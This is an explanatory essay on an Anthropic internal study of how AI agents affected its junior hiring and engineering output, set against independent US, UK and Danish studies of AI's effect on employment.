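Junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company had tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, from 100 to 300 for example, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. If technical hiring tripled, the number of junior hires would have stayed the same. The decline therefore means that Anthropic grew mainly by adding experienced people, not necessarily that it hired fewer beginners.

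AI was at least part of the reason. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that in an April 2026 survey about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. But most managers didn't report reducing hiring, so other causes may have contributed. For example, a famous, fast-growing company can attract experienced engineers who might not have applied two years earlier.

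In August, agents worked six hours for every employee hour across the company and 19 in the research department. 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that these ratios add up the hours of agents running at the same time, so three agents working for one hour count as three hours. An employee who keeps six agents busy all day reaches the company average without producing six times as much.

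The study has better evidence on output. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The adopters added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. The keenest or most productive engineers may have started first.

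Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, discusses the study in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. Because hiring managers emphasize judgment and autonomy, Hochstein infers that they think agents can do the well-defined tasks juniors usually get, but don't yet trust agents with a senior engineer's decisions. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. A company can avoid that problem by hiring people trained elsewhere only if other companies keep training them.

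AI probably has larger effects at Anthropic than at most employers. Anthropic develops the model, its staff know the tools unusually well, and much of its work is programming, where AI is strongest. A hospital or a builder does little programming. Anthropic also benefits if investors and customers believe its agents replace a lot of labor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives for the study and its framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing.

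The study is most useful as evidence of what can happen at a software company that adopts agents everywhere. It can't show how soon other companies will do the same, or whether slower-growing ones would respond with layoffs. Anthropic also found reduced hiring in its interviews with customers, but those companies weren't representative either.

### Where other employment studies agree

Independent studies differ on whether AI has affected employment, in large part because they count different workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list two other studies of entry-level jobs, one by Hosseini and Lichtinger and one by Klein Teeselink. Both used LinkedIn data from the US or the UK and found declines in jobs exposed to AI.

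Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found little sign that AI has affected employment. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, found almost no difference in employment changes between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey. Gimbel and colleagues, whom Massenkoff and McCrory cite, found nothing unusual in how the mix of US occupations changed up to late 2025. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in the state industries most exposed to AI, perhaps because companies that became more productive also grew.

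These results can all be true. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 16% drop in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only 1.3%, which is easy to miss. The Current Population Survey covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the payroll study covers at least 250,000 people aged 22 to 25.

A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard is harder to reconcile because it found minimal effects on the earnings and hours of entry-level workers. Denmark's labor market differs from that of the US, and the studies measure AI adoption differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say researchers still need to work out which of these differences explains the results.

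The overall US labor market remained strong into the summer of 2026. Fortune reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Openings for beginners could still have fallen, because companies can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone.

None of these studies has used Claude's data to predict a change in employment before it happened. Anthropic could now do so, since observed exposure uses conversations from no later than November 2025 and Massenkoff and McCrory plan to repeat their analysis periodically. It could test whether occupations with high observed exposure lose more young workers in 2026 and 2027 than Eloundou's ratings alone would predict. Repeating the test with Copilot data, or with a survey of which workers use AI, would show whether the result depends on who Claude's customers are.
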